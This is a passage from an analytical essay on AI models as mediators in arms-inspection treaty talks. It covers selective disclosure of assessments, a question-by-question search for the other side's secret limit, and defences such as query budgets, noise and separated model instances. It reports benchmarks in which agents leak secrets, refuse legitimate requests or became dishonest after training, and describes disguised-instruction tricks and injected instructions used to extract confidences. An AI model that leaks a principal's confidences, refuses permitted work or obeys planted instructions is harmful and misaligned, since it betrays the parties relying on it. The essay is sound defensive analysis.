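A complete ban would also stop a government from saving face by crediting a compromise to the mediator. A rule that allowed publication only with both parties' consent would let it do so. B would veto the release of 14 and A would veto 18, but both could approve the release of 16 once they had settled on it. Listeners should still discount the endorsement somewhat, because two governments that want a treaty chose what to show them and the treaty's opponents had no say.

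A can also exploit the right to refuse consent. Its minister could announce, "We have asked our neighbours to let us publish the mediator's assessment, and they have refused." This doesn't reveal the assessment, but listeners will infer that it favoured A. Milgrom's reasoning doesn't support that inference here, because A expected B to refuse and so could have made the same announcement after an unfavourable assessment. The agreement therefore needs to keep requests for consent confidential too.

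It is better for the two delegations to agree on the wording of a question, the evidence the mediator will see and the date of publication before anyone knows the answer, and to promise to publish the answer whatever it is. In the example at the beginning, this restores the full value of an honest query. Listeners who start at 50% would move to 67% after an answer favourable to A and to 25% after an unfavourable one.

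Each side would be taking a risk. Listeners would end up, on average, 58% confident that A's position is fair if it is, and 42% confident if it isn't. A delegation that privately knows its case is weak should refuse, but two delegations that sincerely believe they are right could both accept, so overconfidence, usually an obstacle in negotiation, may help here. But agreeing on neutral wording could take as long as agreeing on the treaty, and a delegation that fears the answer can stall over the wording without refusing outright.

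### Publishing the whole log

A delegation that wants to quote an answer could instead have to publish its full query log. With the same invented rates and five independent queries in neutral words, a listener who starts at 50% should respond like this:

| Favourable answers out of five | Belief that A's position is fair |
|---|---|
| 5 | 97% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.4% |

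Three favourable answers out of five should make the listener slightly more doubtful that the position is fair, because a fair position would get four on average. A delegation with only one favourable answer would do better to say nothing.

The operator has to produce the log, because a delegation could compile a misleading one. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, a party that holds a lot of data does best by exaggerating and selecting results that look as honest results would if the exaggerated claim were true. A delegation with a hundred answers could publish four favourable ones, plus an unfavourable one to make the log look honest, and a trusting reader would move to 84%.

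A legal duty to publish is not enough either. Pharmaceutical companies must report the results of many clinical trials, but only 40.9% of trials with results due in the United States in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year limit, according to earlier research cited in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026).

The log must also run up to the day of publication. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a rule under which anyone who discloses a result must also disclose every earlier one. That stops A from hiding failures that came before a success, but not failures that came after it. If A's first answer was favourable and the next four were not, A could publish only the first and leave the listener at 67%, whereas all five would have taken the listener to 2%.

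A limit on the number of queries makes it easier to show that a log is complete. In the model by Dai and colleagues, a party commits to one public test and can then run more in private. These hidden tests damage its credibility only if the audience is unsure how many it could have run. If everyone knows the maximum, the party can run that many tests and publish them all, even if some are uninformative. Suppose the operator announces that each delegation may ask for five assessments. A delegation that needs only two could use the other three to ask for the sum of two and two, then publish all five to show that nothing is missing.

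When the audience doesn't know the maximum, the damage depends on what the party still has to gain. In an example adapted from the same paper, a parliament will reject a treaty if it thinks the chance that the terms are fair is below one third, ratify it with conditions if the chance is between one third and two thirds, and ratify it outright if the chance is higher. If a published assessment leads the parliament to put the chance at one half, the government has a reason to keep asking the mediator in secret and publish only an answer that would secure full ratification. The parliament should then wonder why it has seen nothing more. If the assessment leads the parliament to put the chance at three quarters, the government will already get full ratification, so the parliament has little reason to suspect hidden queries.

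Query logs and query limits don't cover queries that A makes elsewhere. A's staff could try two hundred wordings on the same underlying model through an ordinary account, then submit only the best one to the mediator. The official log would show one query and one favourable answer. This is probably the most serious weakness of query logs. The operator can make this kind of rehearsal less useful by rewriting queries and swapping the sides before the mediator answers. It can also publish the exact query and model version, so that B or a journalist can test the same facts in different words. These tests have to use the mediator's own settings, because a model can behave quite differently through a company's app.

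Publishing logs also harms honest delegations. A query may reveal what a state would accept, and removing that passage gives the state another chance to choose what the public sees. Delegates who expect their words to appear in a newspaper will also stop being frank. The rule should therefore cover only formal requests for an assessment, not private preparation, which a separate instance of the model can handle.

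### A right of reply

If A quotes the mediator, B could have the right to ask the same mediator its own question and publish the answer. With a sycophantic mediator, the public would then hear 14 from A and 18 from B. People could see that the answer depends on who asks, but they still wouldn't know what number the evidence supports.

In a better version, the operator would give the mediator B's objection in neutral wording, along with A's original case, and publish the new assessment beside the old one. If B points out that satellites cannot see inside the storage halls and the number moves from 14 to 16, the public learns why it changed. The operator would have to apply the same checks as for any other assessment, since otherwise the mediator may lean towards B because B spoke last.

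The reply also has to arrive in time. B could get two days' notice of any planned quotation, so that the quotation and the reply appear together. This would be awkward in fast-moving talks, but a delegation that cannot wait two days to quote a neutral mediator probably cares more about publicity than about the mediator's assessment.

### Signed records

A party could also invent a quotation. A fake screenshot takes minutes to make, and B could not disprove it without access to A's private session. The operator can solve this by digitally signing each record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The signed record should contain the query, the complete answer, the time and the model version, so that A cannot attach a real answer to a more innocent question.

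Signatures don't prevent selection, and could make it worse. A signed answer of 14 is more convincing than an unsigned one, even if A got it on the tenth attempt. In Milgrom's terms, a signature prevents the salesman from misstating what he shows, but the buyer still can't tell what the salesman has left out.

The operator can let B detect omissions without showing it the contents of A's sessions. Each time A requests an assessment, the operator adds a long random string to the record, computes a *hash* of it (a short code that changes if anything in the record changes), and sends the hash to B. The random string prevents B from working out the contents by testing guesses against the hash. B then knows how many assessments A has requested but not what they contain. If A later publishes what it claims is a full log, B can check that the log has one record for every hash and that each record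 matches its hash.

This works only if the operator is honest, since a corrupt one could answer A's queries without sending B the codes. It also reveals when A consults the mediator, which B might use to guess what A is worried about. Sending the codes in batches at fixed times would hide when A made the queries, but not how many there were.

### The public's claim to know

There is a good case against so much secrecy. Voters and legislators may have to live with a treaty for decades, so if an AI system helped to choose its terms, they have a legitimate interest in what it advised, what information it had and which company supplied it. Secrecy also protects a bad mediator. If the model consistently favours one kind of state, outsiders can discover this only by examining its assessments, and a strict ban on quotation would stop the disadvantaged side from presenting that evidence.

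The case for secrecy is strongest during the talks. Delegates need to test a concession without reading about it the next day, and a public assessment can make it harder for both sides to compromise. Once A's voters have heard that a neutral mediator supports 14, A's government will find it harder to accept 16. If B's voters have heard that the mediator supports 18, there are fewer deals that both governments can defend at home, even though neither state's interests have changed.

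The public can learn much of what it needs to know about the mediator without anyone quoting it on a live issue. During the talks, the operator could publish the model version, its instructions, the number of assessments each side requested, and how often the mediator withheld one because its answers contradicted each other. An independent auditor could read the complete record and investigate complaints of bias, so a delegation with evidence against the mediator could take it to the auditor instead of the press. Legislators asked to approve a treaty could see the assessments behind its main terms and the queries that produced them, and could hold part of that review in private if necessary to protect military secrets.

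If the talks fail, the states may want to use the same mediator again, and early publication would make them less frank the next time. Publishing after a fixed delay of some years would protect that interest better than permanent secrecy. It would also give each delegation a reason to word its queries in a way it could later defend.

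## Questioning the mediator to learn the other side's confidential positions

A delegation can also exploit the mediator by *probing*, which means questioning it to learn what the other party told it in confidence. In the inspection talks, A's delegation could use its private sessions with the mediator to find out that B would settle for 12.

### How a confidence escapes

The mediator may disclose the secret outright. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an AI agent selling a used car for an owner who has set a secret minimum of $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would take, and the agent tells them. A mediator would make the same mistake if it answered "12" when A asked what B would settle for.

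A mediator that is trying to be helpful may also volunteer a supporting detail. In the car example, the agent adds, without being asked, that the owner seems keen to get the sale over with. In the treaty talks, A might ask for help wording its next offer, and the mediator might reveal B's deadline by advising A to send the offer this week because B's parliament is about to go into recess.

Inference is harder to notice because each answer looks harmless. A asks whether 14 would be realistic, as parties often do in mediation, and the mediator says yes. The mediator can judge whether 14 is reasonable from the evidence about bases and satellites, but whether it is realistic depends on what B would accept, so a good answer draws on B's confidential position.

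### Finding the limit in five questions

Suppose A can name any number of inspections, and the mediator will truthfully say whether B would accept it. B wants more inspections, so it would accept any number at or above its limit and reject any number below it. A knows only that the limit is a whole number from 1 to 32. A's best method is to choose each number so that the answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

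| A asks whether B would accept | Answer | B's limit must be | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 1 to 16 | 16 |
| 8 | No | 9 to 16 | 8 |
| 12 | Yes | 9 to 12 | 4 |
| 10 | No | 11 or 12 | 2 |
| 11 | No | 12 | 1 |

Halving 32 five times leaves 1, so five questions are always enough. No method can guarantee success in four, because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible combinations. In general, finding one value among *n* takes log₂ *n* questions, rounded up. Doubling the range adds only one question, so 20 questions are enough to find a sum of money among a million possibilities.

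A doesn't have to finish the search to benefit from it. After three questions, A knows that B's limit is between 9 and 12, which is enough to make A reject 16. A can also spread the questions over several days and mix them with genuine ones. Each answer can be a plain yes or no, so software that scanned the mediator's messages for the number 12 would miss all five answers.

A real mediator would be vaguer than this and sometimes wrong. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, A would find the exact limit with five questions 59% of the time. If A asked each question three times in different words and took the majority answer, it would find the limit 87% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help if the mediator made the same mistake every time.

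A recommendation can reveal as much as the whole search. If A has a limit of 20 and knows that the mediator always recommends the midpoint between the two limits, A can work out from a recommendation of 16 that B's limit is 12.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Refusing only the questions whose answers would hurt B doesn't keep B's limit secret. A yes hurts B most, because it tells A that B would accept a low number. Suppose the mediator answers "no" when B would reject the number and otherwise says that it can't comment. A can then read every refusal as a yes. A gets a refusal at 16, a no at 8, a refusal at 12, and a no at 10 and 11, and so finds B's limit in the same five questions.

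Refusing only when the number is close to the limit doesn't work either. If B's limit is 12 and the mediator declines to discuss any number within two of it, the mediator will refuse 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the other party can work out that the limit is the middle number.

Refusals can also reveal which subjects are sensitive. If A asks about ten possible reasons for B's position and the mediator discusses only nine, A can guess that the tenth is sensitive. In instructions meant to help agents avoid this, Li and Shi write that a general refusal gives away less than one that names what the agent is withholding, and that even "I can neither confirm nor deny" reveals that there is something to hide.

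The rule is hard to follow. In a sample conversation that Li and Shi present as a success, the agent says it cannot share "the seller's minimum", although their own scoring rules count admitting that a minimum exists as a failure. In treaty talks this slip would be harmless, because everyone assumes that both sides have a limit. But refusing to discuss B's budget problems could harm B by revealing that those problems exist.

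A learns nothing from a refusal only if the mediator would have refused no matter what B's secret was. The mediator would therefore have to refuse every question about what B might accept, including those whose answers would help both sides.

### How often models leak secrets

Researchers have measured leaks mainly in AI agents that negotiate for one side and must keep its secrets from the others. These agents are not mediators, so their leak rates are only a rough guide to how often a mediator would leak.

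In *MAGPIE* (October 2025), Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues built 200 simulated negotiations on subjects such as admissions and electricity supply, each with three to seven agents and up to ten rounds. Every agent had private facts relevant to the outcome. In one version, its instructions listed the facts it must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing them, while in the other it had to work out what was sensitive. GPT-5 then read each conversation and judged whether someone could infer each secret from it. A full leak repeated the secret word for word, while a partial leak revealed some of it or hinted at it.

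| Agent | Partial leaks, told what to protect | Full leaks, told what to protect | Total, told what to protect | Total, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21.5% | 10.1% | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 10.2% | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 8.0% | 56.0% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate even with explicit instructions, but the detailed results show that this was its rate without them.

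Telling the agents what to protect lowered the total by only 4 to 10 percentage points, and most of the remaining leaks were partial. In one negotiation over renewable energy, an agent was hiding plans for a data centre that would increase demand for electricity. It volunteered to another agent that they could not stall because a huge new project was coming. A filter looking for the words "data centre" would not have caught this.

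Nobody in these negotiations was trying to extract secrets, so a determined questioner might learn more. But all five models are now old, and the scores depend on GPT-5's judgement, including of its own agents.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested more recent models in September and measured how much an opponent could learn from a single reply. Another model played the opponent. Without seeing the private facts, it read the agent's reply and tried to reconstruct them. A judge scored how much of each secret it had recovered, *s*, from 0 to 1. Each secret also had a weight, *w*, from 1 to 3, depending on how damaging its disclosure would be. The leakage score is the weighted average:

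*L* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose an agent is hiding a limit with a weight of 3 and a deadline with a weight of 1. If the opponent recovers most of the limit (0.67) and nothing about the deadline, the score is 3 × 0.67 / 4, or about 50%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% on average and GPT-5.5 scored 19%. Three small open models scored between 37% and 58%. In a rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and the constraints on the lease. These scores aren't comparable with the *MAGPIE* percentages, which count leaks over a whole negotiation and give every secret the same weight.

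Huang and colleagues then trained the small models to leak less and examined the leaks that remained. The agents usually avoided answering sensitive questions, but when making a legitimate request they would add a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. A mediator with this habit might tell A that B would find 14 inspections easier if they started next year, and add that B is short of trained inspectors. The case study covered only these trained models, so other models may leak for different reasons.

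In *MAGPIE*, agents that leaked more private information also tended to meet more of the conditions for a good agreement, but Huang and colleagues found almost no relationship between usefulness and leakage in their trained models. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent could do them without the private facts, while the secrets in *MAGPIE* were part of the problem the agents had to solve. A mediator's task is closer to those in *MAGPIE*, because the parties tell it their limits so that it can use them.

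### Keeping secrets by refusing too much

In Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, the other party probes, flatters and pressures the agent. Thirteen models each handled 36 core tasks under three sets of instructions, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise five times. An agent failed if it harmed its principal, for example by revealing a secret, acting against the principal's interests or refusing a legitimate request.

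Nine of the models failed in fewer than 20% of conversations. As a group, they leaked a secret in 12% of conversations on the core tasks and 18% on a set of new tasks. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75% of conversations, but leaked in only 3% on the core tasks. They usually failed by refusing too much. For example, an agent might decline to summarise its principal's own notes because they contain confidential information.

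As a mediator, such a model would probably keep B's limit secret, but it might also refuse to remind A of what A had said. Li and Shi tried protective instructions and several kinds of further training, but none of the variants both leaked little and rarely refused unnecessarily. They did not test the same models on ordinary two-party requests, so it is unclear whether the models refused because an opponent was present or because they are cautious in general.

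Training a model to resist opponents may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonest behaviour and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest but easier for scammers to exploit. A mediator needs both honesty and resistance to exploitation, since it must answer A truthfully without revealing what B told it in confidence.

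### Deliberate attempts to extract secrets

In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated client. Depending on the model, they stated the client's limit in 2% to 80% of their 1,435 negotiations. Each situation had seven versions, in which the other side used different tactics. In one version, the other side asked directly for the client's limit or invented a reason to need some other private fact. The share of these negotiations in which the model revealed what the other side asked for ranged from 2% to 56% across models.

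Yet on average, models disclosed the limit only about one percentage point more often in this version than when the other side was cooperative. Some of the questions were about other secrets, which would dilute the effect, but many agents seem to reveal their limit without being asked. One agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit and threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145, which was the client's secret limit. The provider paid $145.

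Liu also measured how much a client loses when its limit is disclosed. A simple rule-based agent secured 70% of the gain available above its client's limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent secured nothing. The other side was a script that always offered exactly the disclosed limit, which is harsher than most current language models. Liu cites research in which models often failed to exploit a limit they knew. Experienced diplomats would presumably exploit it more effectively.

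The most effective tactic, disguising a request as an instruction the agent had to follow, raised the share of negotiations in which the agent breached its duties by 16 percentage points. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trick from an MIT competition in which 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used disguised instructions to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had said they would give.

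Vaccaro and colleagues do not say how often the trick worked, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even at the time. The agent also ranked in the bottom 4% of the competition on its opponents' ratings of the experience. A delegation that used the trick on a mediator would not get such ratings, because the party it harmed would not be in the conversation.

Probing can also be friendly. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competitor called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get the best deal. It was good at both reaching agreements and claiming value. The article does not show how much of that success came from information its opponents gave away.

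### From an agent to a mediator

No published experiment appears to have given a mediator model both parties' secrets and then had one party try to extract the other's. Some studies come close, including *Who Should Know What?* (2026), in which a mediator proposed trades in 30 simulated markets and each trade needed both parties' approval. When the mediator was told what everything was worth to each side, its proposals came close to the largest possible total gain. When it had little or only coarse information, the parties did better by negotiating directly. These results are a good reason to trust a mediator with secrets, but the study did not measure whether the secrets stayed confidential.

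In the trials in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, the students' roommates were fictional, so no real opponent had confided in the system. Hale and Gratch gave their mediators both sides' priorities, but the seller had no private session in which to ask about the buyer's priorities.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, study a single model that handles several parties' private data and answers queries from people who may be trying to extract it. They warn that secure hardware is not enough, because the model can still leak secrets in its answers. Their applications include answering questions about a confidential document, but none involves negotiation. They define a leak as sensitive information appearing in the output, so A's five-question search would not count as one, since "yes" and "no" contain no secrets. Liu's count of sentences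 that state the limit would also miss the search.

A mediator could leak more than an agent representing one side, because it has less reason to be suspicious of the person asking. Li and Shi instruct an agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, but a mediator can't treat the party questioning it that way, since that party is one of its principals and has a right to its help.

A mediator may, however, leak less often than an agent, because it doesn't have to make B's case to A. An agent has to argue for its client and often reveals secrets in its arguments, as with the $145 credit. Without a direct test, we can't tell which difference matters more.

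### Does sycophancy help the questioner?

A model that tries to please the person it is talking to will tend to answer A's questions and add useful details. Li and Shi claim that the tendency behind sycophancy is the root cause of agents' failures to protect their principals. This is plausible, but they did not measure how sycophantic their models were or check whether the more sycophantic ones leaked more.

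A sycophantic mediator may also tell A that B will give way when B won't. Suppose B's limit is above 10, but the mediator answers as if it were 10. A searches for the limit by asking whether B would accept one offer after another, and the mediator says yes to 16, no to 8, yes to 12, yes to 10 and no to 9. A wrongly concludes that B would settle for 10. The answers are consistent with one another, so A can't detect the mistake from them.

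If A then overconfidently holds out for 10, the talks may fail, even though a deal that both states preferred to none was possible. B would lose the treaty despite having kept its secret.

Which effect is stronger may depend on the question. If A asks outright for B's limit and the mediator has 12 on file, the mediator can copy the number, and A will learn the truth. If A asks whether B would really walk away over one inspection, the mediator has to make a judgement, which leaves more room for flattery.

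A delegation could also correct for flattery by running the search twice, first sounding confident that B would accept 10, then sounding worried that B would insist on 14. If the answers point to 10 the first time and 14 the second, the mediator is probably echoing the delegation's expectations, and B's limit may be near the middle. That is only an estimate, because one expectation might skew the answers more than the other. A delegation that trusted the first set of answers would be worse off than one that had never asked.

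To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give two parties secret limits and have each tell its own to the mediator in private. One party would question the mediator and then estimate the other's limit. The researchers would repeat this with more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. They would also need a comparison in which the mediator never learned the other party's limit, because a model might guess it fairly well from the public offers. They could conclude that a secret had leaked only if the estimates were more accurate than in this comparison.

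If the estimates became more accurate as the mediator became more sycophantic, increased disclosure would be the larger effect, whereas flattery would be the larger effect if they became less accurate and moved towards what the questioner hoped to hear. The researchers should also record the final terms and the number of failed talks, because even an inaccurate estimate can help the questioner. If A wrongly believed that B's limit was 13 inspections, it could still push for 13 and get a deal that B would accept, three below the 16 that the evidence supports.

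## Protecting confidences from a questioning party

A's five-question search works because the mediator has access to B's limit and its answers depend on it. The weakest defences rely on the mediator's discretion. Stronger ones restrict how many answers it gives or make them less precise, and the strongest ensure that nothing A can talk to has ever had access to B's limit. With each defence, the parties lose some of the help that a better-informed mediator could give.

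### Agreeing on what to pass on

Rules for human mediators differ on whether they may repeat what a party tells them in private. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution adopted, forbid a mediator to convey anything from a private session, directly or indirectly, unless the party who disclosed it consents. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on International Commercial Mediation* (2018) lets the mediator tell the other party the substance of what was said, unless the speaker made confidentiality a condition. But UNCITRAL's Mediation Rules keep the information confidential unless the speaker agrees to release it, as the Civil Mediation Council (2021), a British body, pointed out. The SCC (2025), a Stockholm arbitration institute, also requires the speaker's authorisation.

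It is safer for an AI mediator to treat everything in a private session as confidential by default, because a delegation may type for an hour and won't remember to mark every sensitive sentence.

Consent also has to be specific. Fannin (2002), in *Mediator's Golden Rule in Caucus*, advises mediators to close each private session with a short recap of what they may and may not share. She warns that hints and winks can break a confidence as easily as words, and that even describing a party's reaction to news may break one. At a 2018 panel described in CPR's *Decline of Dialogue* (2021), a lawyer went further and said an effective mediator must review exactly what they can tell the other side.

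An AI mediator could follow this advice exactly. At the end of B's session, it would draft the sentences it proposes to pass on, such as "B is more worried about the storage halls than about the launch sites." B would approve, edit or delete each one, and software would deliver only the approved text. This would prevent the mediator from offering the date of B's parliamentary recess as a helpful detail without B's approval. But the mediator would still have access to B's limit of 12 when A asked whether 14 was realistic, and an honest answer would indirectly reveal that limit.

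Fannin also tells mediators not to ask for a party's bottom line, at least until the party's last move of the day. A party that names a figure may end up negotiating with the mediator over a different one, and a mediator who takes the figure literally may give up on a settlement close to it. If the mediator is a language model, not asking also ensures that it can't leak the figure. But a mediator who doesn't know both parties' limits can't tell whether any deal is possible, and finding that out was a main purpose of the private sessions.

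### Secrets that decide the outcome

Some confidences matter so much that keeping them seems to mislead the other party. *When "Don't Tell the Other Side" Creates an Ethical Problem*, from the Canadian law firm Torkin Manes, describes a dismissed employee who is suing her former employer and has not found work. She tells the mediator in private that she has a job offer, which her lawyer has advised her not to accept until the mediation is over. When a panel of mediators discussed such cases, some held strongly that her silence amounted to a misrepresentation and that they would have to withdraw unless she corrected it. This surprised the mediator who wrote the article, who had assumed that mediators simply keep such secrets.

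Something similar could happen in the inspection talks. Suppose A has argued throughout that inspections disrupt its bases, then tells the mediator in confidence that it will close half of those bases next year. The mediator can urge A to tell B. It can also keep relaying A's arguments, within the limits in the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), which covers lawyers who mediate. They may pass on a party's statement if they make its source clear, but may not lend credence to a statement they know is false. In Achar's *The Mediator's Tightrope*, for example, a mediator may report that a party calls its offer final, but may not say she believes it if she knows the offer isn't final.

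If the mediator withdrew, B would notice that it had quit just after meeting A, and would suspect a secret. The states can make the problem less likely by agreeing to a treaty that requires each to declare its bases and any planned closures, and lets either leave if the other's declaration proves false. B would then have some protection even if the mediator kept A's confidence.

### Training a model to withhold

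Developers can also train a model to be more discreet. Huang and colleagues did this with their three small open models. Each model wrote several replies to the same message. The reward for each reply combined its usefulness for the agent's task, *U*, with its leakage score, *L*, which a judge based on what an opponent model could reconstruct:

*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*

and training made the replies that scored above their group's average more likely.

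| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Prompting the models to reason about loyalty before replying was less dependable. It cut Llama's leakage to 19.3% but made almost no difference to Marin's. The guessing opponent seems to have been an important part of the training, because leakage was 22.6 points higher when the researchers left it out and had the judge compare replies directly with the list of secrets. Two of the trained models kept more than four fifths of their improvement when they faced an opponent they had not trained against. They did not appear to be lying more, since false or misleading statements turned up in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after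 training.

The improvement in secrecy was much smaller on PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's test in which an opponent probes and pressures the agent. The trained Qwen model harmed its principal in 12.0% of conversations, down from 41.7%, but its leak rate fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%. The larger gains were measured on single replies, whereas a private session contains many. A mediator's task is also harder than an agent's, because it must help each party while keeping the other's secrets. Training of this kind should reduce careless disclosures, but two states could not rely on it against a delegation that is trying to extract a confidential figure.

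### Query budgets

A correct yes-or-no answer carries at most one *bit* of information, so A needs five answers to be sure of finding B's limit among 32 possible values. A *query budget* limits how many answers A can get. With two answers, A can be sure of narrowing B's limit only to eight values, and with three answers, to four.

The budget has to count information as well as messages, because the single reply "about 12" carries most of the five bits. It also has to cover the whole delegation, or five delegates could each ask one question. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) shows formally how privacy losses add up from round to round, and warns that an observer who links several negotiations may infer information that no single negotiation reveals. The budget should therefore carry over if the same states return to negotiate another treaty.

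An honest delegation may also reach the question limit, since it could easily have twenty questions about B's concerns. The operator can't tell which questions are part of a search.

### Answers that are sometimes wrong

The mediator could make each answer less informative by getting some of them wrong on purpose. If a yes-or-no answer is right with probability *p*, it carries at most

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

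| Answers that are right | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed to find one value in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | about 18 |
| 70% | 0.12 | about 42 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 172 |

If each answer is 80% likely to be correct, A needs about 18 answers even if it chooses its questions well, and a few more to be nearly certain. Noise works best when the mediator also caps the number of answers. If A gets only five, its chance of identifying the exact limit is at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, whatever it asks.

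These figures assume that each answer has its own independent error, so a delegation that could ask as many questions as it liked would still work out B's limit. A more durable method is for the mediator to alter B's limit once, at the start, and answer every question as if the altered figure were true. If it changed 12 to 14, A's five questions would lead to 14, and further questions would give the same answer. If A knew that the error could be as large as three, it would learn only that B's limit was between 11 and 17.

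Honest users would get the same wrong answers. If A sincerely asked whether B would accept 16 and the mediator wrongly said no, A might abandon a treaty that both states wanted.

Deliberate errors are also hard to reconcile with the ethics of mediation. The American Bar Association holds that a lawyer-mediator may not say an offer is the best the other party will make if she knows it isn't. It reasons that parties expect an opponent's lawyer to exaggerate but trust what a neutral tells them. This is stricter than its earlier suggestion, in 2006, that mediators should face no higher standard of truthfulness than advocates. If two states agreed in advance that one answer in five would be wrong, neither would be deceived about the method, but they would have chosen a mediator whose word they couldn't rely on.

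Random offers avoid this difficulty because an offer is not a factual claim. In July 2026, Rani tested them for an agent that bargains for one side. In an example from the paper, Alice will pay up to $3,000 for health insurance, and her agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The insurer can infer from the shrinking steps that her limit is close to $3,000, even if encryption hides the figure.

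The aim is *differential privacy*, which means that two nearby limits should produce almost the same range of behaviour. For limits of 12 and 13, and any set of possible records of the talks, it requires that

P(record in the set, if the limit is 12) ≤ e^ε × P(record in the set, if the limit is 13) + δ

and the same with 12 and 13 exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that an observer can hardly tell the two apart. When the mediator's answers are right 80% of the time, one answer can shift A's odds between two limits by a factor of four, and two answers by a factor of sixteen.

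Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations and added random noise to the agent's offers, with more in the early rounds. Rani then tested whether three machine-learning programs could estimate the client's limit to within 5% of the possible range.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Programs' success in inferring the limit | 82% to 83% | 33% to 40% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |

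Guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded about 10% of the time, so the noise hid much but not all of the information. Negotiations also took 1.43 times as long. Rani reports that the client's outcome improved slightly, from 0.890 to 0.908, but this score is the agreed price divided by the client's limit, so a higher score means that a buyer like Alice pays more.

The programs were trained on negotiations without noise, which made their task harder. A version that adapted to the noise did only 1.6 points better, though Rani tested only one such version. All of the programs only observed the offers, so Rani leaves open how well the method would work against an opponent who chose its own moves to reveal the limit, as A does when it probes.

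### Refusals that reveal nothing

A refusal leaks information when the decision to refuse depends on the secret. Confidential databases have the same problem, and one solution researchers use is *simulatable auditing*. The system decides whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The questioner has the same information and could have predicted the refusal, so being refused tells them nothing new.

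Suppose the two states agree that the mediator's answers must always leave at least eight possible values for B's limit. A asks whether B would accept 16. Either answer would leave sixteen values, so the mediator truthfully says yes. A then asks about 4. The true answer is no, which would leave the twelve values from 5 to 16, but a yes would leave only four, so the mediator refuses to answer. If it refused only when the true answer was too revealing, a refusal would tell A that B's limit was 4 or less.

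A can still ask whether B's limit is 8 or less, because either answer leaves eight possible values. The mediator says no, so A learns that the limit is between 9 and 16. After that, the mediator must refuse every question that could narrow the range further.

Most confidences are not numbers, and the operator can protect those with a separate screening model. It reads A's questions and the public record but none of B's confidences, so its decisions can't depend on them. Every question it blocks gets the same stock reply after the same delay. But it will make mistakes. For example, it might misread "Is 14 realistic?" as a question about satellites and bases and pass it to a mediator that has been given B's limit.

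A mediator that gives the same refusal every time also withholds answers that would help both parties. Suppose A is about to break off the talks and asks whether any deal is possible. The mediator has the information to say yes, because nine numbers would suit both states, but it has to give the stock reply.

### Keeping the secrets apart

A more reliable approach is to keep B's secrets away from anything that talks to A. The company can run a separate instance of the model for each side. Each instance sees only the public record and what its own side tells it, and the two share no memory. A third component receives both sides' limits but doesn't converse with either side. It does one calculation and sends both sides the same result at the same time.

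A can then question its instance for as long as it likes without learning more about B's limit than A's own adviser could have told it. The instance may still guess, and a sycophantic one may guess that B will give way. Whenever it talks about B, it should make clear that it has no inside information, or A might mistake a guess for a leak.

The component in the middle should take its input through a form that accepts only numbers and choices from a list. If it were a language model that read free text, A could hide an instruction in its submission telling the model to include B's limit in the result. The entry that won on claiming value in the MIT negotiating competition used a trick of this kind, which such a form would prevent. The company would also have to keep B's confidences out of shared logs and away from any staff who help A.

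Separation removes much of what makes a private session useful. The mediator can no longer warn A that its next offer will offend B for reasons B explained privately, or tell A that B would give up five inspections a year for an earlier start. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the AI mediator that often suggested trade-offs could see both sides' priorities. The middle component could make up for some of this loss by collecting priorities on several issues and proposing a package, but it can't ask follow-up questions, so it will miss anything the form leaves out.

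### The mediator's proposal

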